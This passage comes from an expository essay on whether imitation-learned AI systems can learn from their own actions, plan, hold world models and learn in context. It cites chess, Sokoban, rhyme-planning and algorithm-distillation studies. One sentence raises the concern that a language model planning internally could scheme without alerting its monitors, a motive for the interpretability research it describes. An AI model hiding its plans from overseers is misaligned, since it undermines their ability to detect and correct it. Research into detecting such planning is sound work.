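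The correction is to treat the predictor's own action as an intervention, which researchers on causation write as do(a). The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the prize's location determined it. The predictor chose without knowing the location, so its probability of opening box 1 is some number q wherever the prize is:

P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

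The q cancels, so the choice no longer counts as evidence, but what the predictor finds in the box still does. In general, an imitator should learn from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

In a single round the delusion only makes a prediction worse, but over many rounds it also makes the imitator's choices worse. Ortega and colleagues model five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by three. But if the imitator treats its own play as an expert's, the play multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, so they double overall despite the loss.

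In one sample run, an imitator of this kind played the same bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. In a second run it also settled on a bad machine, and in a third it happened to settle on the best one. When past plays counted as interventions, the imitator tried several machines in all three sample runs and ended up playing mostly the best.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the guess now looks like good evidence, and the model's later words may build on it.

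More records of the expert would not help, because they would all show the expert finding the prize. In Ortega and colleagues' solution, the imitator plays while an expert who knows the hidden fact supplies the move the expert would have made. Training adjusts the imitator towards the expert's move but leaves the imitator's own move in the history. The procedure resembles DAgger, but the reason for it is different. DAgger's advantage shrinks as the imitator gets better at predicting the expert, whereas the bias this procedure corrects remains however large the model is and however many records it has.

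A fixed record stops being usable as soon as the imitator does something different. If the imitator opens box 2 where the record has box 1, the record does not show what would have happened. A record that begins with box 2 cannot replace it, because in that game the prize was in box 2. This problem is small when the observations soon reveal the hidden fact, and it disappears if the imitator can see the fact from the start.

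Fixed records can sometimes be enough if extra assumptions hold. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, describe an airline whose staff set profit margins using knowledge of seasons and events that the records omit. Operating costs, which the staff do not know at the time, also move the recorded prices. A clone would learn to copy some of these cost movements as if they were the staff's decisions. Shao and colleagues show how to remove this noise if it adds to the expert's action and is unrelated to noise from more than a known number of steps earlier. Their method uses the older part of the history, which cannot reflect the current noise, to separate the noise from the expert's action. This gives the best guess at the expert's action that the history allows, but it cannot recover an event that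 left no trace in the records.

Practice can also correct a delusion. Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and five had random settings that only the experts knew. The model learned to predict that the lock would open once it had flipped the last switches, since this always worked for the experts. The researchers then had the model play, and trained it further on its own games, labelled by whether the lock had really opened. The gap between its predictions and the true chance of success, on a measure where zero is a perfect match, fell from 1.3863 to 0.1773. Its success rate hardly changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%, while a model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05% of the time. Practice mainly corrected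 the model's overconfidence, and nearly all its skill came from imitating the experts.

### When the records come from worse players

Douglas and colleagues also describe a mistake about the player rather than the world, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times in a row. The player always wins with three diamonds, wins half the time after opening with a heart, whatever comes next, and always loses after opening with a diamond and later choosing a heart. The best plan is to choose three diamonds.

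Suppose a predictor trains on 8,000 games by players who choose at random. About 4,000 open with a diamond, and 1,000 of those win. The other 4,000 open with a heart, and 2,000 of those win. If we prompt the predictor for the opening move of a winning game, it will output "diamond" with probability ⅓, because 1,000 of the 3,000 winning games opened with a diamond.

That describes the random players accurately, but it is a poor way to play. After a diamond, the only way to win is to play two more, so a predictor conditioned on winning always does. It would win every game it opened with a diamond and only half of those it opened with a heart. It still opens with a heart more often, because the players it learned from usually didn't follow a diamond with two more.

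Retraining the predictor on its own winning games fixes this. Out of 3,000 new games, it opens 1,000 with a diamond and wins them all. It opens the other 2,000 with a heart and wins 1,000. The winning games are evenly split, so the next version opens with a diamond half the time. Since a diamond now wins twice as often as a heart, each further round doubles the odds of opening with a diamond.

| Player | Odds of diamond to heart | Chance of opening with a diamond | Chance of winning |
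|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1:1 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Predictor conditioned on winning | 1:2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1:1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2:1 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4:1 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on a best policy in any finite game that ends in a win or a loss, as long as the original players sometimes tried every available move. If nobody had ever opened with a diamond, for example, there would be no winning games with that opening to learn from, and retraining could not introduce it.

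They tested the idea on tic-tac-toe with a Decision Transformer, a sequence model that takes the desired result as part of its input and predicts moves to match. It trained on all 255,168 possible games and then played against a random opponent, with a win worth 1 and a draw ½. When asked to win, it averaged 0.71 moving first and 0.62 moving second. The researchers then twice trained it on 10,000 of its own games. Its average moving first rose to 0.82 and then 0.83. Its average moving second rose to 0.68 after the first retraining and stayed there after the second, even though it had moved first in all the retraining games.

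Most of the improvement came in the first round. Measured incoherence did not fall steadily, and for the player moving first it ended slightly higher than it began. This does not refute the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence disappears in the limit. But the experiment gives stronger evidence that retraining improves play than that it does so by removing incoherence.

### Choosing the successes brings in reward

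In the card game, every update uses the ordinary cloning loss, but the model comes to predict diamonds more often because they lead to wins. The reward affects training through the choice of which games to keep.

When a model starts to train on its own successes, filtered imitation pushes its weights in the same direction as a basic reinforcement learning method would. In that method, the model plays a batch of games. For each game, the method computes the change in the weights that would make the moves more probable and multiplies it by the game's reward. It then averages the results over the batch. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, the lost games contribute nothing, so the average is the change that cloning would make on the winning games, apart from a constant that affects only the size of the step.

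Butlin objects that cloning takes no account of where the learner's outputs lead. Retraining a player on its own wins does, because the opening diamond becomes more probable as a result of what the player can do two moves later. A model trained this way seems to meet his conditions for agency, even though each update looks like imitation.

Filtering the teacher's games has a weaker effect. It can change how often each of the teacher's actions appears in the training data, but the learner still gets no results from its own actions. In the card game, filtering corresponds to the first step, from the random players to the predictor conditioned on winning. That step raises the chance of winning from ⅜ to ⅔ but makes the opening move worse. Training a language model only on another model's successful trajectories is this kind of filtering.

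Correcting self-delusion requires the real results of the predictor's own actions, but nobody has to select the successes. If the predictor in the box game trained on all of its own games, including the ones with frogs, it would learn that the box it picks contains a prize half the time. An experimenter who wants to know what imitation can do without reward should therefore check both whether the learner acted during training and whether anyone discarded its failures.

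### When plain copying is enough

Cloning from fixed, unfiltered records should reproduce an expert's results if the expert used no information that the copy lacks, the records come from players as good as the one we want, and the conditions of Foster and colleagues' theorem hold. Those conditions often hold only roughly, and researchers have recently studied what happens when they fail.

A student network is often smaller than its teacher and cannot represent everything the teacher does, but it may not need to. Suppose the robot chooses between two equally short corridors by some complicated rule. A small network might fail to learn the rule but still learn that both corridors lead out. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, prove that a learner can match the expert's results without observing any rewards, provided that it can ask the expert about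 situations it reaches itself and can represent how much future reward each action would bring if the expert took over afterwards. They also show that no method using only fixed records can do this in general unless the number of records grows with the number of situations or the complexity of the expert's policy. In experiments, their method beat both cloning and DAgger, and its advantage was largest when the learner's network was much narrower than the expert's.

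Copying is also harder when the recorded actions contain mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that must match a perfect expert but has access only to a noisy one, which makes a random error with probability η at each step. In the worst case, the number of recorded runs the learner needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − η)^(T+2), where T is the number of steps in a run. For 100 steps, 1% noise multiplies the requirement by about 2.8, and 20% noise by nearly 8 billion. If the learner can query the noisy expert about situations the learner itself reaches, the requirement grows only polynomially with T.

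If the expert has a 20% chance of error at each step, only about one run in a thousand gets through 31 steps without a mistake. But a learner that stays on the right path can ask the expert about one step at a time, and the expert is usually right about each.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this on a small language model that had to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7. Cloning learned fastest when the expert was free of noise, but with 20% noise it learned nothing. Standard on-policy distillation also learned nothing from the noisy expert, even after more than a million interactions. Their own method reached perfect accuracy. It differs from standard distillation mainly by having the student always write its most probable next token during training, so its own random choices do not lead it off course. Asking the expert is therefore not always enough, because the learner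 also has to reach situations where the answers are useful.

Continuous actions can be harder to copy than discrete ones. A copy can choose exactly the right token or the right turn at a junction, but its steering angle will nearly always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for some apparently harmless control problems, a simple copy's error grows exponentially with the length of the task. For discrete tokens, the growth is at most polynomial. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies committing to several actions at a time and collecting more varied demonstrations as ways to reduce the problem. Exponential growth is a worst-case result, and Foster and colleagues' walking robot, which also had continuous actions, showed no such growth.

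The hardest condition to check may be that training finds the lowest possible loss. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) says that no method can guarantee this for policies such as neural networks, and that no known study examines how the remaining error affects performance. A low loss on held-out records is not a good substitute for that guarantee. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, cites a comparison of six methods on eight manipulation tasks in which a low loss did not guarantee success. In that comparison, learning from human demonstrations solved some tasks that the reinforcement learning methods could not. The survey recommends that engineers look for causes of failure in the data, the training choices and the conditions of use before blaming supervised learning, and that they test a copy by having it carry out whole tasks.

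## Does an imitator learn to plan, or only which moves a planner makes?

An imitator that completes tasks as well as its teacher may still choose its moves without planning, by a simpler rule such as following the wall of a maze. To find out whether it plans, researchers have to look inside the network, and they need a definition of planning they can test there.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, separate three ideas:

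- A plan is a sequence of future actions.
- A network causally represents a plan if a simple model can read the plan from the network's internal state, and if editing that state changes the later actions to match.
- Search means generating several complete or partial plans, predicting how each would turn out, and choosing the one with the highest value.

Suppose an engineer can read "left, straight, right" from the copy's network while it is still at the first junction. That alone doesn't show that the copy is planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Its future outputs are easy to predict from its internal state, but it isn't planning them. To test for planning, the engineer has to change "straight" to "right" inside the network and see whether the copy then turns right at the second junction.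 If it does, the network represents a plan and that representation affects its moves, even if the network never compared that plan with another.

### A chess engine and its copies

Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess programs, picks a move by searching through many possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without searching, after learning from Stockfish's estimates. They collected about 530 million positions from 10 million games played on Lichess. Stockfish had 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning for each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken about 24 years to compute one after another.

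They compared three training targets, using small networks with 9 million parameters. In the Elo ratings below, the clone is set at zero, and a player with a 200-point lead should win about three-quarters of the points.

| What the network predicts | How it picks a move | Puzzles solved | Rating, same number of games | Rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's estimate for a move | Highest estimate | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
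| Stockfish's estimate for a position | The move that leads to the worst position for the opponent | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's best move (behavioural cloning) | Most probable move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

A position has about 30 legal moves, so the same games gave the first network about 30 times as many examples as the others. When all three had 40 million examples, its lead over the second disappeared, but the clone was still about 250 points behind both. Ruoss and colleagues think this is because recording only the best move discards everything Stockfish computed about the other moves. They suspect that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap. Rusu and colleagues' Atari students did worst when trained on value estimates, so these are not always the better target.

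The main result comes from a network with 270 million parameters, trained to estimate the value of each move. A small program outside the network runs it on every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate. In fast games against people on Lichess, this combination reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move in the sequence was right. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so memorisation can't explain the score.

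The teacher, Stockfish, is still much better than the network. It solved 99.8% of the puzzles, and in a tournament among programs it was rated 2711, while the network was rated 2299. At that gap, the network should score about 9 points in 100 games against Stockfish. Search also improves networks that already play well without it. In the same tournament, a network from another engine, Leela Chess Zero, was rated 2418 without search and 2858 with a search of 400 simulations per move.

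The network's losses are what one would expect from a player that sometimes fails to look ahead. Chess masters who reviewed its games found that most of its losses to other programs came from a single tactical blunder. It also played worse in unfamiliar positions. The 9-million-parameter network's rating fell from 2054 to 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start.

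The network also has trouble finishing games it has almost won. In one game, the small network could force checkmate in three moves, or in five by another route. Both routes fell into its highest band of estimates. Because the network has no memory of its earlier moves, it can start on one route, switch to the other and sometimes lose its winning position. To work around this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move whenever both it and the network rated all of the network's top five moves more than 99% likely to win. The rating of 2895 therefore includes some help in won positions from Stockfish, the network's teacher.

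None of these results shows whether the network looks ahead. It could play the same way without looking ahead if it had learned from billions of examples to judge very accurately which moves tend to win.

### Future moves inside Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined whether a network from the chess engine Leela represents future moves. Leela combines the network with search, but they studied the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares and updates them over 15 layers.

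The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

Activation patching tests this in four steps:

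1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability it gives to the correct move.
2. Make a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affects this network's choice but barely affects the weaker network's. Run the network on the changed board and save its activations.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with the saved ones.
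4. Measure how far the log odds of the correct move fall. For a move with probability p, the log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)).

A large fall means that the square held information the network needed. In the tenth layer, patching the destination of the player's next move after this one (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers patched the other squares one at a time, leaving out the first move's destination and the square they had changed. The largest fall among these 61 squares averaged 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%.

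The information about the later move also has to reach the first one. A transformer passes information between positions in its input through components called attention heads. One of this network's 360 heads often carries information from the later move's destination back to the first move's destination. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections all at once had much less effect.

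The third piece of evidence came from a probe, a simple model trained to read one fact from the network's activations. Given the first move, the probe identified the destination of the player's next move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not computing the answer by itself.

### Is Leela's network an imitator?

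According to Jenner and colleagues, Leela's developers trained this network by supervised learning on the results of an earlier model's searches, not by having it play for reward. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes the same approach for newer Leela networks, which were trained on a fixed set of games from an older reinforcement learning run. In that run, a similar network played itself, searching 600 nodes (positions in the search tree) per move.

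This makes the network a student distilled from a teacher that searches. It also learned to predict whether a position would end in a win, a draw or a loss, so it is not a plain behavioural clone. Reward had shaped the teacher too, but the student received no reward for its own moves, and those moves had no effect on what it saw in training.

If Butlin's claim about language models is that networks in general cannot learn to look ahead without such feedback, Leela's network is a strong counterexample. It chooses the knight move partly because of the rook move that will follow.

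Supervised learning can teach a network to look ahead because the loss penalises every wrong prediction of the teacher's move. In a position like the knight sacrifice, a rule based on how the board looks now will often predict the wrong move. A network that works out part of the continuation will predict the teacher's move more accurately.

Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead was likely, and they did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended their work on the same network. A probe found some information about moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, though its accuracy at that distance was low. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network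 more likely to choose the other line, which suggests that it takes both lines into account.

This look-ahead depends heavily on the type of position. The head that carries information back matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and much less when the first three moves land on three different squares. It also matters more when the line ends in checkmate. Cruz concludes that the evidence is not enough to tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

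The two are compatible. In many of these puzzles, the network seems to consider a later move before choosing the present one, which counts as planning. The patterns may determine when it does so. There is much less evidence that the network has a general search procedure that works equally well in any position. Jenner and colleagues suggest that Ruoss and colleagues' network might look ahead too, because it has a similar design and strength, but neither study tested whether it does.

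### Planning learned from reward

Researchers have found longer plans in networks trained by reward. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one move to the next. A probe applied to that state could predict with over 90% accuracy which way the boxes would move up to 50 steps later.

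The researchers then edited the state so that the probe read a different direction. The network's action changed to match the new direction in 49% of cases. In 83% of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked without an obviously ruinous push. This meets their definition of a causally represented plan.

The network's plan also improves with more computation. Six extra steps of computation before the first move raised the success rate by 4.7%. The network sometimes walks in circles before a move it cannot undo, and its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. A clone trained on its moves would learn to walk in the same circles, but it would plan during them only if planning helped it predict later moves.

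Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compares competing plans by their value, though they say they have low confidence in this. Bush, Chung and colleagues studied the same type of network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and found more that resembled search. In their examples, the network drops a route that turns out to be blocked, and builds plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

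The Sokoban network looks much further ahead than Leela's, at fifty steps compared with seven moves. But Sokoban has no opponent, and its recurrent network can keep working on one plan throughout a level, whereas Leela's network starts afresh at every move. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reward teaches planning better than imitation does. A fairer test would train two networks of the same design, one by reward and the other on records of the first one's play, and then apply the same probes and edits to both.

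### Planning ahead in text

Predicting text can also encourage a model to look ahead. A writer who types "an" before "accountant" has usually already chosen the noun, so a model that works out the noun early will predict the article better.

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning of this kind. The model must internally represent a later word, and that representation must cause it both to write the word and to choose earlier words that fit. They study this partly because a model that plans without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting the people monitoring it.

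Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models on unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The two smallest models always continued with "a". The largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it. Features for "accountant" (internal patterns with an identifiable meaning) were already active before it wrote "a" or "an". Switching such features off made the models less likely to write "an", and making the features five times stronger fixed many of the cases where a model had failed.

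That is planning one word ahead, but a rhyme can require planning a whole line. In earlier work that Hanna and Ameisen build on, researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line of verse that ended in "grab it". The model represented "rabbit" in advance and wrote a second line that led up to it. When the researchers altered that representation, both the last word and the words before it changed.

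Results from other models are mixed. The larger Qwen-3 models completed more than half of their couplets with a rhyme, but Hanna and Ameisen found no sign that the models shaped the rest of the line to fit the rhyme. In *What's the plan?* (2026), researchers could change the rhyme by intervening at the line break in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. The others continued to use the rhyming word in the first line, so a researcher using only a probe would have found plans that the models weren't using.

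These experiments are weaker evidence about imitation than the chess results. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial assistant and the Qwen-3 models were instruction-tuned, so their planning may not come from text prediction alone. The open models are also small by current standards. Planning improved with size in the Qwen-3 family, so larger models may plan further ahead.

### What wide competence requires

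In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any policy that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals contains a model of its world. They also prove that a tester can extract this model without looking inside the network, by setting goals and watching what the policy does. In the theorem, a world model is an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cautions that people also use the term for many other things, including video generators and learned simulators.

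Suppose a robot's wheels slip on 20% of its left turns at one junction, and a tester wants to discover this from the robot's choices. The tester sets a goal that the robot can achieve in either of two ways:

- flash a red light, then make the turn 50 times and slip at most k times;
- flash a green light, then make the turn 50 times and slip more than k times.

The robot can't control the slips, so it does best by flashing the light that goes with the more likely result. It should flash green if k is 3 and red if k is 20. The tester raises k in steps of one and notes where the choice changes. A perfect robot switches at k = 10, which is 10 slips in 50 turns, or 20%.

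The general result limits the error in each estimated probability P:

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of sub-goals the policy can pursue in sequence, and the policy must achieve every goal of up to n sub-goals at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy. For P = 0.2 and n = 101, the best possible policy gives an error of at most 0.057. The limit is the same for a policy that succeeds only a tenth as often if n is 1,001. Even modest success at very long tasks therefore requires accurate knowledge of the effects of actions.

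The theorem does not cover policies whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such a policy can be perfect at those goals without revealing anything about these probabilities. They also assume that the world has finitely many situations, that the policy can fully observe them, and that the policy never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to policies that randomise and worlds they can only partly observe, as long as δ is below ½.

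The proof uses only the policy's choices, so it holds however the policy was trained. If a clone responds to every goal exactly as a sufficiently competent reinforcement learner does, the tester will extract the same world model from both. An imitator this broadly skilled must have learned what its actions lead to, at least in this sense.

Many imitators cannot pursue that range of goals. The copy in the maze only heads for the exit and Leela's network only plays to win, so the theorem doesn't apply to either, however well they perform. A language model that follows instructions comes closer to meeting the requirements, but someone would need to test it on long sequences of goals. The requirements may be looser in practice. In a simulated world with 20 situations, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model from an agent that failed completely at some goals.

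A policy can also contain a world model without planning. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the model exists, not that the policy uses it to plan. A lookup table with the right action for every combination of goal and history would satisfy the theorem. Cifuentes points out that when the environment is only partly observed, a policy can be optimal for the goals in the proof by making one informed choice at the start and then moving at random. Similarly, the robot with the slipping wheels needs to know which light to flash but does not need to plan the 50 turns that follow.

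## Can an imitator copy the ability to learn?

Suppose someone bricks up a corridor in a maze that the robot runs every day. The robot will find another route if the engineers restart its reinforcement learning, but the frozen copy may drive up to the bricks every time. A copy that does this can reach its goal only when its training covered the obstacles in its way.

But a network can also store what it has learned outside its weights. A transformer takes a stretch of recent events, called its context, as input. If yesterday's failed run is in the context, a network with fixed weights could still choose a different corridor today. Researchers call this trial-and-error learning "in-context reinforcement learning". According to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), its main sign is that performance improves as information about the task builds up in the context.

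### Copying a learner's whole history

The copy in the maze trained on records of a robot that had finished learning. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded the learning as well. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a separate reinforcement learner on each of many related tasks. Save everything it observes, does and earns, from its first random moves to its last competent ones.
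2. Train one transformer to predict each recorded action from the events before it, with a context long enough to span several episodes (complete attempts at the task).
3. Freeze the transformer and give it a new task with an empty context, which its own actions and their results gradually fill.

The loss is the usual cloning loss with a longer input:

loss = −Σ ln P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here aₜ is the recorded action, oₜ is the current observation, and hₜ₋₁ is the history of observations, actions and rewards up to that point. The transformer takes the recorded rewards as input but receives none of its own during training. It should learn to improve because the recorded learners kept improving. To predict a learner's actions in its 500th episode, the transformer has to work out from the previous few episodes how well the learner was playing, and then predict slightly better play.

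In the simplest task, Dark Room, the player starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and has 20 steps to find a hidden goal. It knows only its own coordinates and earns a point when it reaches the goal, which stays in the same place across episodes. A harder version hides a key and a door, which makes 81² = 6,561 possible tasks, of which fewer than 2,000 appeared in training. A third task uses camera images of a three-dimensional maze with a hidden platform.

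In all of these, the frozen transformer improved over repeated episodes of tasks it had not trained on. Laskin and colleagues compared it with a network trained to adapt to new tasks through a billion steps of reinforcement learning. The transformer matched that network on the grid tasks and came within 13% of it in the three-dimensional maze. In an experiment with ten slot machines, the odd-numbered machines usually paid best during training and the even-numbered ones during testing. The transformer did nearly as well as the algorithm it had learned from, so it had not simply memorised which machines were good.

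Copying the ability to learn depends on having records of improvement. A second transformer, trained with the same long context on expert play alone, failed to explore or learn on most tasks. When both transformers started with a mediocre learner's play in their contexts, the expert-trained one stayed at about that level, while the other improved until it was nearly optimal.

The method also fails if the context is too short or the training tasks are too few. The transformer needed a context of two to four episodes to become nearly optimal. With 1, 9 or 18 training tasks, it did not learn at all on new key-and-door tasks. With 37 to 151 it learned a little, and it did best with 1,212 and 2,424.

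### How much of the learning did it copy?

An agent would do well in Dark Room if it simply returned to where it last earned a point, and wandered until it had earned one. Critics of the experiment suspect that the transformer learned a rule like this, and argue that tasks which differ only in the goal's location are barely different. The rule would also explain why training on experts failed. Experts always reach the goal, so their records never show what to do after an episode without reward.

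Following this rule is still a limited kind of learning, because the result of one attempt changes the next. But the rule is a search procedure for one family of tasks, whereas the algorithms that produced the records can learn many kinds of task from scratch.

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive what a perfect imitator of this type would do. Given a history x, it would choose action a with probability

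P(a | x) = Σ P(M | x) × P(a | x, M)

The sum runs over the tasks M in the training distribution. The imitator estimates which of these tasks it faces, then acts as the original learner would in that task. The formula gives no guarantee for tasks outside that distribution, where the imitator's behaviour depends on how well the network generalises.

The bricked-up corridor could be such a case. In Laskin and colleagues' records, the goal never moved during a learner's history. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) points out that a model trained on histories from unchanging tasks may learn to keep relying on whatever used to earn a high reward, without learning to detect that the task has changed.

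Memory is another limit. Ma and colleagues inserted 50 irrelevant steps halfway through a slot-machine task. A transformer with a short context lost its earlier results and had to explore again. They then added a second network that compresses older events into a fixed-size summary. With the summary, the model continued where it had left off after interruptions of 200 steps, though it had trained only on interruptions of 50.

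Even with a better memory, however, the weak algorithm that had produced its records still held back Ma and colleagues' model on the key-and-door task. In *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by favouring histories that showed clear and stable improvement, much as filtered imitation favours successful runs.

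### Learning to experiment from recordings

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a system can learn to experiment from records of another system's experiments. The researchers simulated five variables, A to E, and changed how the variables affected one another in every episode. An expert program set each variable in turn and observed what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used its findings to choose which variable to set. The researchers trained a network on these records by behavioural cloning and then let it run its own experiments.

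In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the tests, E depended mainly on D or on a chain of influences that ran through D. The network found this link through its own experiments and used it to earn nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E.

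The network could also choose which variables to test. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to set each of those once and ignore the rest, even when it had never seen those five together.

Ortega and colleagues' box game does not contradict this, because its expert had information that was missing from the records. Lampinen and colleagues' expert began without knowing how the variables were connected and found out by experiment, so the records contained everything it used to choose its final action.

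The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The task involved objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. One of these properties determined which object earned a reward, and the model could alter objects to find out which one. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two properties, and the test used the third. Chinchilla could handle the third property only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. It was also helped by having a list of options to choose from, and by the researchers' selection of examples that worked well for the first two properties.

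The problems were small, with few possible experiments, and Lampinen and colleagues expect systems that also learn from their own actions to do better. Even so, their network did more than copy the expert's conclusions. It learned to discover facts that were not in its training data.

### A teacher that never has to search

A student can learn to explore even from a teacher that doesn't. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a goal behind one of three doors. The teacher knows which door it is and goes straight there. A student trained only on the teacher's runs learns to pick at random from all three doors, even after a failure, so it needs three tries on average.

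In this method, the student acts first. Suppose it tries door A and finds nothing. The training program adds this failure to the student's input and trains it to predict what the teacher would do in the same task. In training tasks where A is wrong, the teacher goes to B half the time and to C the other half, so the student learns to try one of those. If A and B have both failed, the teacher always goes to C. The student now needs only two tries on average.

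The student is still trained with the cloning loss, and the teacher never demonstrates a search. The student learns to search because its failures rule out some of the places the teacher might be heading. Ortega and colleagues' remedy for self-delusion has the same structure.

In 11 environments, including household navigation and robot manipulation, the students earned about twice as much reward as other methods for the same amount of exploration. They needed up to 100 times fewer interactions than reinforcement learning and explored better than frontier language models. Poddar and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the performance lost to the student's prediction errors grows in proportion to the number of episodes, whereas it can grow with the square of that number for a student trained on fixed histories.

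The method requires a teacher that already knows the answer to every training task. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) notes that most of the evidence on in-context reinforcement learning comes from small models trained from scratch on games or robotics. In 2025, language models still did worse than standard algorithms on slot-machine tasks.

### Byrnes's case against imitating a learner

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks experiments like these miss the most important kind of learning, in which a learner discovers things nobody showed it and then builds further discoveries on those. His main examples in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) are a person who spends 20 years becoming an expert and AlphaZero, a program that became a very strong chess player by playing against itself.

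Byrnes imagines a transformer that trains on the moves a deep Q-network (DQN) makes while learning the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes predicts that it will not keep improving over the next ten million moves to a level far above the DQN's best in the training data. To do that, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to the DQN's weights using only its temporary activations. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would find the DQN's learning algorithm and run it, but no real computer could carry out that search.

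Readers of the post debated how many reasoning steps a transformer can chain together. While it predicts one token, information passes only from lower layers to higher ones, so the number of layers limits the number of steps. One reader replied that a model can get around this limit by writing notes, which return the top layers' results to the bottom layers as input.

Byrnes answered that notes on an unfamiliar subject are no better than a textbook. Suppose a model has trained on text with all linear algebra removed, and now has a linear algebra textbook in its context. To understand eigenvectors it must first understand matrices, and since its weights don't change, it has to work out again what a matrix is for every token it writes.

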